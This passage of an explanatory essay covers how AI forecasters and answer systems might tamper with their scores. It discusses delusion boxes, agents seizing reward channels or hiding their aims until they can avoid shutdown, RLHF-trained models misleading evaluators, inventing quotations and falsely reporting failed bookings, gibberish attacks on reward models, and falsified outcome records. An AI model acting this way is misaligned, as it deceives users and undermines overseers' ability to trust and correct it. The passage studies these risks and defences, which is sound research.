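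One of Ring and Orseau's agents gains 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise, which makes it the closest of their agents to a question-answering system. They argue that it will use the box. The agent makes mistakes while learning how the real environment works, and it makes more of them if the environment is complicated. It makes fewer mistakes learning that a box exists, because this is true in many of the environments it considers possible. Once the agent considers it more likely than not that its environment has a box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. Its predictions are then right every time, and it receives no further information about the world. The equivalent for a bankruptcy forecaster would be to make every record read "no" and always forecast zero.

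Ring and Orseau's agent never makes a dishonest prediction. A fixed rule predicts the most probable next observation, while a separate part of the agent chooses actions that will make those predictions correct more often. The tampering comes entirely from the part that acts. An oracle whose only output is a number has no such part, so its forecast would also have to be its means of influence. A forecasting agent that searches the web or runs code before it answers is closer to Ring and Orseau's agent, because it takes actions apart from its forecast.

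For the agent that seeks reward, they give a threshold. Let P be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P. If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. It will therefore use the box no later than the point at which

P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r at 0.79, the agent starts using the box by the time P reaches 83 percent, and may well start sooner. The figure is slightly higher than the 79 percent for a single question because Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest behaviour earns a perfect reward wherever no box exists.

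Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, not full proofs, and the results assume much of what critics of the wider argument dispute. One assumption is that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires. In the first version, nothing in the environment can damage or replace the agent, so it also risks nothing. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent comes to behave like one whose only goal is survival. The prediction-seeking agent tends to do the same, but it faces a conflict because the box would hide dangers along with the rest of the world.

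The incentive to control the score depends on what the agent is scored for. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains most when an observation rules out many possible environments. It avoids constant use of the delusion box because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself.

### Two explanations of the same scores

Real systems don't start out with a delusion box, so they would have to discover that their score comes from something they could control. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover this by experiment. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world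 is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is the number that reaches the camera. The two numbers have always been the same, so past rewards cannot show which hypothesis is correct. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that reward matches the box. From then on, the agent has reason to control what reaches the camera.

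A forecaster faces the same ambiguity. Its score may track how well the answer matches what happened to the company, or the score may be whatever number arrives. As long as the scoring chain works, 10,000 scored forecasts support both explanations. The forecaster might not need an experiment, because ordinary mistakes would provide the same evidence. When a clerk enters "no" for a company that went bankrupt, the forecast is scored against the clerk's entry. A system that later learned of the bankruptcy would have evidence that its score depends on the record rather than on the company.

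A system can reason this way only if it can observe its scores. In the training methods described earlier, scores never appear in the model's input, so the model couldn't compare them. It could still reach the same conclusion by reading about how developers train models like it.

Cohen described the argument's six assumptions in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. For each one there are systems that wouldn't satisfy it, several of which Cohen names:

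| Assumption about the agent | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | A system trained for one narrow task that never needs such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally when uncertain and sees the value of information | An agent that Cohen designed specifically not to |
| It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended | A chess program |
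| It can run experiments cheaply | A system that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions are rich enough to give it control of its reward | A system limited to a short list of permitted outputs |
| It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible | A system no more capable than its overseers |

The chess exception helps show which question-answering systems the argument covers. For a program that has only seen chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving a planet, a computer and software that judges the game, so a rational agent would not bother testing the complicated explanation. Cohen says this changes for tasks that already require an understanding of computers and cameras, because the agent then needs to add very little to its picture of the world. Forecasting bankruptcies is such a task.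 A good forecaster has to understand courts, filings, databases and clerical delays, so it could easily form a hypothesis about the database that scores it.

The interviewers suggested holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent that they don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adjust its explanation to "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button that cancels it". Each exception makes the unwanted explanation a little more complicated. Enough exceptions might lead an agent to dismiss the explanation, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work.

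Cohen also answers the objection that a system with nearly perfect scores has little left to gain. An agent that is almost certain of maximum reward for a very long time can still make it more certain. Suppose a system expects a billion more scores of 1, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all. Cutting that chance to one in ten million raises its expected total by 900 points. The 100 percent thresholds in the earlier table depend on future scores being safe, which may not be true for a system with a long future. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter take this reasoning to an extreme, concluding that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference.

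That conclusion needs all six assumptions and a very long horizon, whereas falsifying a single record requires much less. But Cohen told Hear This Idea that a capable agent with long-term plans would avoid small-scale tampering, since people would notice it and shut the agent down. The thresholds support this, because the prospect of being switched off raises the required chance of success from 0.4 to 79 percent. A capable system that plans far ahead might therefore behave well until it was confident of success, so its good behaviour before then would be weak evidence about its motives. A system that counts only the score on its current question has much less to gain, but the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it, because it doesn't value the later scores it would lose.

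### Whether a trained system pursues its score

All of these results assume that the system picks its outputs for their expected score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes this assumption for systems trained with reinforcement learning. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and argues that training an agent with rewards will not usually produce a reward optimizer.

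The argument starts from the premise that a reward during training changes the system, making the kind of behaviour that preceded it more likely in similar situations. Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever computations recognise rubbish and pick it up. The AI may later learn that the button causes the rewards. If the AI pressed the button itself, this would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, but nothing in its training has given it that aim, and a future spent pressing buttons would contain less tidying. Similarly, a forecaster trained on thousands of past bankruptcies may have learned to weigh debts against cash. On this view, learning where its scores are stored would not give it a reason to change them.

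Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce systems that aim for high scores because it selects for high scores. Turner points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim for it above all else. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things just as much as pursuing reward. The mathematical guarantees that some learning methods find the best-scoring behaviour do not settle the matter, because they depend on the agent trying everything, and an agent that never tampered in training has never had tampering reinforced.

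Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, so the objection doesn't challenge Ring and Orseau's conclusions about their idealised agents. Turner disputes whether real training produces anything like those agents.

In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one of trying to do the task, so training will favour it over time. A lack of exploration would prevent this only if the rewards matched the task perfectly. Otherwise, the two policies lead to different actions during normal training, even without any tampering.

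Errors in the record show how strong this pressure might be on a forecaster. In the earlier example, the record is wrong at random one time in twenty, and a system that reports the true 0.7 instead of 0.68 loses only (0.70 − 0.68)², or 0.0004, per question. Now suppose the system can tell which one question in twenty the resolver will get wrong. On those questions the best forecast of the record is 0.3, so a truthful 0.7 loses 0.16, which averages 0.008 over all questions. The pressure to aim for the score is therefore twenty times as great when the mistakes are predictable. Predictable mistakes reward a system for modelling its scorer, though predicting a faulty record isn't the same as tampering with it.

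It is hard to say whether training responds to such small differences. Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, thinks an agent could end up favouring the task, the reward or both, and that it is difficult to predict which. He also says that other features of a training method, such as techniques that discourage complicated solutions, could outweigh a slight advantage in score.

Cohen's reply to Hear This Idea concerns systems that have to work out what to do as they go. An agent that moves from one unfamiliar video game to another can't rely on fixed habits, because each game has a different objective. It has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This reply is strong for general-purpose agents and weaker for a forecaster that always faces the same kind of question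 under the same rule. But a language model told to maximise its Brier score has a reason to pursue a score regardless of how it was trained, and it still has to interpret whether "score" means the intended one or the observed one.

In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the claim to policy-gradient training, a family of methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward. The method described earlier for comparing scoring rules for language models belongs to this family. But Turner also says that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-focused reasoning, because all the tasks involve reward, and that the essay doesn't analyse systems that start as pretrained language models. Many current forecasters start this way and are trained on a broad range of tasks.

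The argument faces a further difficulty once training ends. *Two notions of a goal* separates agents whose training has stopped, which only choose actions, from agents that keep learning as they act. If a frozen system pursues a score at all, it pursues something it learned to represent earlier. Treating it as if it still optimised its training reward can lead to a reassuring prediction. Everitt and colleagues say that when training labels come from an independent source, the system keeps acting as if its answers don't affect the labels, even if they now do. A forecaster trained only on finished events might therefore ignore a real opportunity to influence its record, even if it chooses its answers for their score.

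The argument is best read as conditional on the system picking outputs for their expected score. The thresholds, diagrams and delusion box describe what follows if it does, however it came to do so. Turner's definition suggests testing whether a particular forecaster meets this condition by offering it a choice between a correct answer that the scorer will mark wrong and an incorrect answer that the scorer will mark right.

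## Influencing the human or AI judge through the answer

An oracle that can only write text can't change an entry in a database of bankruptcies, but it can influence its judge, because the judge reads every answer. The answer affects what the judge believes, which affects the verdict that sets the score. Whether the company actually goes bankrupt affects the score only through the evidence the judge has.

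A question-answering system's outputs are meant to reach the judge and affect the score, so one premise of the argument that such a system would seize its scorer holds by design. Failed attempts to influence the judge can also have little downside for the system. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on judges' verdicts makes answers more convincing without making them more correct.

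### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this process on two tasks with independently established correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

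Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question, too little to carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

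Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. Evaluators also accepted far more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's verdicts on arguments for an answer | 41.0% | 65.1% |
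| Reading | Model of chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A rough calculation suggests why training might favour persuasion. Suppose a model is right half the time, and judges accept 80 percent of its correct answers and 41 percent of its wrong ones. Judges then accept 60.5 percent of its answers overall. If they come to accept 65 percent of the wrong answers, overall approval rises to 72.5 percent with no gain in accuracy. To reach the same approval rate through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 81 percent of the time.

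The evaluators put in at least as much time after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. Depending on the set-up, between 71 and 90 percent of individual evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to the flawed reward as the cause. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the exact percentages may not carry over to stronger systems or more careful judges.

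### Selective evidence

On the reading task, the trained models sometimes misled people by quoting real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. This selective quotation is gaming, and an evaluator who looked up a fragment would find it in the passage. The models also invented statistics and quotations, which is input tampering if the judge can't check them in the time allowed.

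Experiments on conspiracy theories give some idea of how much an AI can persuade people by selecting true facts, without lying. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. About 91 percent of the theories were false by the researchers' fact-check. With no restriction on lying, a standard model arguing in favour raised belief by 11.9 points. In a separate study, the same model was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments and still raised belief by 4.6 points, a third or more of the unrestricted effect. Some of that remaining effect may come from falsehoods, since 5.9 percent of the restricted model's checkable claims were still clearly false, down from 22.8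 percent.

Paltering is misleading people with literally true statements. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that praises a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. They found that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful to users' decisions.

### False confidence

Liang and colleagues also measured what happens when a system has nothing to report. Their simulated shopping assistant had to tell a customer whether the cheapest of three products had a feature the customer wanted. The customer could see only the price. In some cases the assistant knew that the feature was present, in some it knew that it was absent, and in the rest it had no information. The researchers compared a model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction:

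| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before | Claimed the feature was present, after |
|---|---|---|
| It was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, it said so 62.3 percent of the time before training and 9.7 percent afterwards. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

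This route matters a great deal for forecasters because a forecast is always partly an admission of ignorance. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters mark down answers that express uncertainty, and that training therefore produces systems that assert things by default. Its argument is conceptual, but the shopping results are consistent with it. Under the squared-error formula, a forecaster who believes 70 percent and reports 95 loses 0.0625 of expected score, but a judge who takes confidence as a sign of competence might reward the same exaggeration.

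### Answers too complex to check

On the programming task, the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' trained model wrote were harder to read than the untrained model's, with fewer separate helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic ran a few tests instead, usually three to five, and the trained model's faulty programs could pass all of them. In one example, a program by the trained model passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem looked worse because it failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

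Training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests from the original collection and didn't use the evaluators' tests. The model had apparently learned what simple tests tend to look like, and this carried over to the evaluators' tests. A judge can't simply mark down all complicated answers, because some questions need them. For example, a sound forecast of an airline's bankruptcy might involve a hundred leases and a dozen loans.

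### Flattery

People tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. In both experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering responses about 9 percent higher than that of non-flattering ones. The bias is modest, but training can magnify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when it will.

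They start from the best solution to the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises straying too far from the original model. Under this solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose a user wrongly believes that an airline has already filed for bankruptcy. The original model agrees 20 percent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If the reward model gives 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, the rate of agreement rises to 40 percent at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 2 and 83 percent at β = 3. A model that agreed only once in 1,000 times would still agree just 2 percent of the time at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues draw the general lesson that a model with firm knowledge of its own has little flattery for training to amplify.

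A reward model that favours corrections on average doesn't always prevent this. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while agreement scores 5 one time in 20 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. At β = 1, the exponential gives so much weight to the rare high scores for agreement that agreement rises from 20 to 56 percent. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one has a similar effect without further training.

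Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing flattery. This doesn't remove any flattery the model had before that training. The method also requires developers to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is hard when the belief is about the future.

All of these systems exploit biases that their raters already had. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies something closer to control of the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, only 2 percent of these users were gullible and would reward the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The trained model encouraged those users' habits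 and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't detect the difference.

In another set-up from Williams and colleagues, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to report a successful booking. This is input tampering, because the report falsifies the only evidence the user has. In a third set-up, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a pleasant experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would try it, raising its score by changing the state of the person giving it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and no real users took part in any of the experiments.

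Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can't tailor its answers to an individual rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. An oracle that answers the same analyst every day could tailor its answers to that analyst.

### One conversation or eight weeks

The models in those training experiments had at most 27 billion parameters. The best evidence on how persuasive stronger systems are comes from studies in which researchers told an AI to change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The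 AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from writing more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

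A judge who grades on overall impression would be exposed to the same effect. A typical 14-minute conversation contains 37 claims, which gives a reader about 23 seconds per claim, too little to check even one properly.

A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, appears to contradict these findings. The researchers assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments overstate the danger to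 democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no sign that the persuasive power seen in studies has had an effect outside them.

Both objections have less force for a judge than for a voter. Most people can avoid an argument about economic policy by changing the subject, but a judge has agreed to read the whole answer and decide whether to accept it. The open conversation is therefore the better comparison for a single verdict. Even that may exaggerate the risk, because the researchers instructed their AI systems to persuade, while an oracle would have to learn to do so from its scores.

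### Lasting change to the judge's standards

The eight weeks of covert argument are more relevant to the last route, a gradual change in how the judge marks. If a system adds up its scores over many questions, an answer that made the judge more generous by 0.01 on each of the next 999 questions would add 9.99 to its total, almost ten times the most that a single answer can score. A system whose episodes last one question gains nothing from this. General leniency also doesn't help under training methods that subtract the average score of a group of answers, since all the answers in the group would benefit equally. A shift towards the system's own style, such as a new taste for short, confident forecasts, could still help under those methods, because it changes which answers score above average.

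So far the evidence suggests that such changes are small or short-lived. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. However, a judge in regular contact with a system would be repeatedly exposed to its persuasion. Costello and colleagues also found that trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation with an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 after one with an AI that argued against it. The gap was small, and in a second study it fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the misleading system gained at least as much trust as the honest one, and a judge who trusts a system more is likely to check it less.

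These studies measured opinions and trust, not grading. A change in grading standards would also be hard to detect because the standards are already inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. It recommends asking raters to score the same items twice to identify reliable ratings. Designers could use the same method to detect drift, by mixing months-old answers into a judge's current work and comparing the new marks with the old.

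### AI judges and learned reward models

A program that judges answers doesn't tire and has no vanity, but it has weaknesses that no person has. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find text that would score highly on a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark. The text it found was meaningless in any language. On 100 test questions, reference answers by GPT-5, a capable OpenAI model, scored 17.5 on average. Gibberish from two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and beat the reference answer 97.6 and 100 percent of the time, respectively. Random text scored below zero, so the high scores came from particular patterns that training had found, rather than from nonsense in general.

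The attack needed only the scores, which any system trained on a reward model also receives. But Zhang and colleagues made the attack easier by scrambling the model's output so that the search left ordinary language, and by removing the usual penalty for straying from the original model. Normal training is less likely to stray so far. Their result shows that worthless answers can get very high scores and that training can find such answers, but not how often an ordinary system would find them.

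Much simpler tricks have worked on AI judges. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a stock word such as "Solution", or even a single colon, earned high marks regardless of the answer's quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working product that identified defects and explained them, with an AI judge grading the explanations. An automatic search for better instructions found some that made the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the precision of the defect reports didn't change.

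The reward model and the judges applied the same rule throughout, so all of these results show gaming. The injected instructions described earlier would count as control.

A person would immediately recognise gibberish or a lone colon, so having someone occasionally read the highest-scoring answers would catch these failures with little effort. This check would help much less in Wahi's case, where the explanations presumably read well, or with the arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

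### Debate

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a judge, and the most ambitious is debate, the contest between two systems described earlier. Everitt and colleagues say its appeal is that it gives the user a powerful way to find flaws in any answer. If one system cites an airline's debt due in March, its opponent gains by revealing that the lender has already extended the loan. Both systems still have an incentive to influence the judge, but debate also rewards them for exposing each other's influence.

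The proposal assumes that a falsehood is harder to defend under attack than a truth. Costello and colleagues tested a weaker version of this assumption, that truth is more persuasive when only one side speaks, and found no such advantage on average. In their first study, an AI with its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger. But shifts of 40 points or more were more common among participants who heard the case against the conspiracy (16 percent) than among those who heard the case for it (7 percent).

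After the misleading conversation, participants had a second one in which an AI rebutted the specific false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging for debate, but the correcting AI had an easier task than a debater would, because participants learned that the first AI had misled them and the first AI had no chance to respond. In a real debate, each side would accuse the other of lying, and the judge would have to work out which accusation was true.

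Debate alone doesn't limit the number of claims a judge must assess. If two systems each made 37 claims, the judge would face 74. A length limit would help, and Hackenburg and colleagues' result for the slowed-down AI suggests that it could remove a good part of the advantage that comes from quantity. But it might also hurt the honest side if explaining why a short false claim is wrong takes a long paragraph.

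### Critics, warnings, time and tools

A critic is a separate system that points out flaws in an answer and leaves the verdict to the judge. This assumes that the critic finds the flaws that matter and that the judge can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, even one they would never have found alone. Williams and colleagues tried something similar, using a stronger language model to screen conversations for harmful behaviour and remove them from the training data. The screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from travelling, with remarks about the weather in New York. The screening model had more trouble recognising this subtler tactic.

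*Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its influence, but removing facts and reasoned arguments from its replies did. The participants may have been right to ignore the warning, since the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories. The result suggests that warned people still respond to what looks like evidence, which protects a judge only if the evidence is good.

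Giving evaluators more time than they had in Wen and colleagues' study would help only if careful checking exposed the errors, and the study's results give a reason for caution. One of its reward models for the reading task learned from evaluators who had no time limit. After the question-answering model was trained with that reward model, evaluators limited to three minutes still accepted 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent. The study didn't test whether those evaluators would have caught the errors with an hour each.

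Giving the judge tools helps only if a machine can check the part of the answer the judge can't. The programming evaluators could run the code, but they wrote only a few simple tests, which the trained model's programs passed. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested debate, critics or similar aids on errors that mislead people, which are harder to catch than ordinary mistakes.

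Better checking worked most clearly when Wen and colleagues used it during training, rewarding programs for passing the full set of tests, 34 on average, instead of the two simplest. No equivalent check exists for a bankruptcy forecast until a year after the system makes it, when somebody records whether the company failed.

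## Interfering with the recorded outcome, the answer key or the stored score

Someone can change an entry in a database of bankruptcies, even though flattery has no effect on it. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy. The forecast scores 0.19 if the company files and 0.99 if it survives. It also scores 0.99 if the company files but the record is wrongly set to "no". Changing the record therefore raises the score exactly as much as preventing the bankruptcy would, and it is usually far easier. For an airline, it might take one stolen password instead of a billion-dollar rescue.

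Once a forecast p is in, changing the record from "yes" to "no" changes the score by

(1 − p²) − [1 − (1 − p)²] = 1 − 2p

A forecaster who said 0.5 gains nothing from the change, one who said 0.1 gains 0.8, and one who said 0.9 loses 0.8. Forecasters who were confident and wrong gain the most.

### Threats against a reporter

Traders on a prediction market resemble forecasters who have already submitted an answer, because they have placed their bets and the official outcome decides who gets paid. In March 2026, some traders on Polymarket tried to change the evidence for an outcome. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported a missile impact in central Israel, and *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes death threats from people who wanted him to rewrite the report. They were betting on a question titled "Iran strikes Israel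 on…?", which depended on whether a missile had hit on March 10. Traders had wagered more than $14 million on that date, according to Fabian's account as quoted by Fox News (2026).

Some people tried to persuade Fabian without threatening him. Another journalist passed on an acquaintance's request that he change the report, and at least one trader offered him a share of the profits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the threats frightened Fabian enough for him to consider revising the report, which could have let people who had bet against a strike win. He left it unchanged, went to the police and published his story.

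The missile had already landed, so the traders couldn't change the event, but they could still try to change the report of it. Training a forecaster on past events therefore gives only limited protection, because the record can be tampered with until someone has settled the outcome and stored it out of reach. Developers who finalize every recorded outcome before training starts, as in *Future-as-Label*, prevent this tampering too.

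This case shows that people will try several methods on a single reporter when enough money depends on one news item. The pressure failed here, and one case can't show how common it is. An AI forecaster that outputs only a probability can't write to a reporter, but one with email or web access could, and it could also publish a false report for an automated resolver to find.

### Scoring rules that discourage sabotage

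Economists and computer scientists had already considered forecasters who interfere with events. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worry that a market on terrorist attacks might reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch might reward sabotage. They call a scoring method principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to hurt whoever asked for the forecasts (the principal), and they work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

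For example, suppose the designers of the bankruptcy forecaster want the company to survive. They keep the squared-error formula but add 1 to the score if the company survives. This bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honest forecasts still score best. If the forecaster gives bankruptcy a probability of p, survival scores 2 − p² and failure scores 1 − (1 − p)². Survival therefore scores 2 − 2p more than failure. This difference is never negative, so the forecaster can't gain by pushing the company into bankruptcy.

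The bonus has a different effect on someone who can change the record. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes that the chance of bankruptcy is 0.7:

| What the forecaster does | Squared-error score | Score with the survival bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 0.7 honestly | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Causes the bankruptcy and forecasts 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arranges a false "no" and forecasts 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

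The bonus removes the gain from causing a bankruptcy but raises the gain from entering a false "no" from 0.21 to 0.91. If a failed attempt scores nothing, as in the earlier threshold calculation, the chance of success needed to make the false entry worthwhile falls from 79 to about 55 percent. The bonus also gives the forecaster a stake in the company's survival, which might be a drawback for designers who wanted a disinterested oracle.

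No other formula based on the forecast and the record can solve this problem. Shi and colleagues' principal prefers one outcome to another, and the scoring rule can build in that preference. A designer worried about false records wants the record to be true whichever outcome it shows. The formula would have to ensure that neither a false "yes" nor a false "no" raises the score after any forecast. Only a formula that gives the same score for "yes" as for "no" does that, and its scores wouldn't depend on what happened to the company. The 2009 result applies to records only where people can falsify them in one direction. For example, the survival bonus would help if anyone could add a false bankruptcy filing but nobody could delete a real one.

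Shi and colleagues also prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned method, which protects against sabotage, can in the worst case cost the principal on the order of n times as much as a method without that protection. This matters less when the forecaster is an AI system, whose score costs nothing to award, than when forecasters are people who want real money.

### Competing forecasters

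Hudson's joint scoring rules make a forecaster compete with another forecaster, which removes its reason to influence events. In the earlier hospital example, where extra care cuts a patient's risk of dying from 90 to 20 percent, the hospital would ask for forecasts with and without the care before deciding whether to give it. If a forecaster working alone is honest, it expects a squared-error score of 0.84 if the hospital gives the care and 0.91 if it doesn't, because the outcome is easier to predict without the care. It therefore gains by falsely claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90 percent. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody can test the claim.

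Hudson adds a second forecaster and gives each one its own score minus the other's. The hospital acts on whichever forecast is more favourable to the patient. If one forecaster puts the risk with care at 95 percent and the other puts it at 20 percent, the hospital gives the care, and the first forecaster is 0.56 behind. If both are honest, each scores 0 whatever the hospital decides, so neither gains by steering the decision. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition removes the incentive to steer the decision. In toy experiments, training on zero-sum scores also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

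The subtraction works the same way on a false record. If both forecasters know that the record will read "no", both forecast 0 and they tie. But Hudson's main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and a forger usually knows something that its rival doesn't. Suppose one forecaster secretly arranges a false "no" on whether a company will go bankrupt, while its rival forecasts a 0.7 chance of bankruptcy. The forger forecasts 0 and scores 1, the rival scores 0.51, and the forger finishes 0.49 ahead. A secret false "yes" would put it only 0.09 ahead. Joint scoring therefore shifts the incentive towards the false record that the rival considers least likely.

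The same weakness applies to events that a forecaster secretly causes, but a bankruptcy is hard to hide because it involves creditors, lawyers and a court. A single altered entry may go unnoticed for months, so joint scoring protects records less well than events. It works best when the competing systems have the same information, such as two copies of one model with access to the same files, because neither can surprise the other. It gives no protection if a system can overwrite its final score, because the overwriting happens after the subtraction.

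### The BrowseComp answer key

Many tests of AI systems have an answer key prepared in advance. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which one copy of the model coordinated the work. This copy had no direct tools and delegated research to other copies, called subagents, which could search the web, fetch pages and run code.

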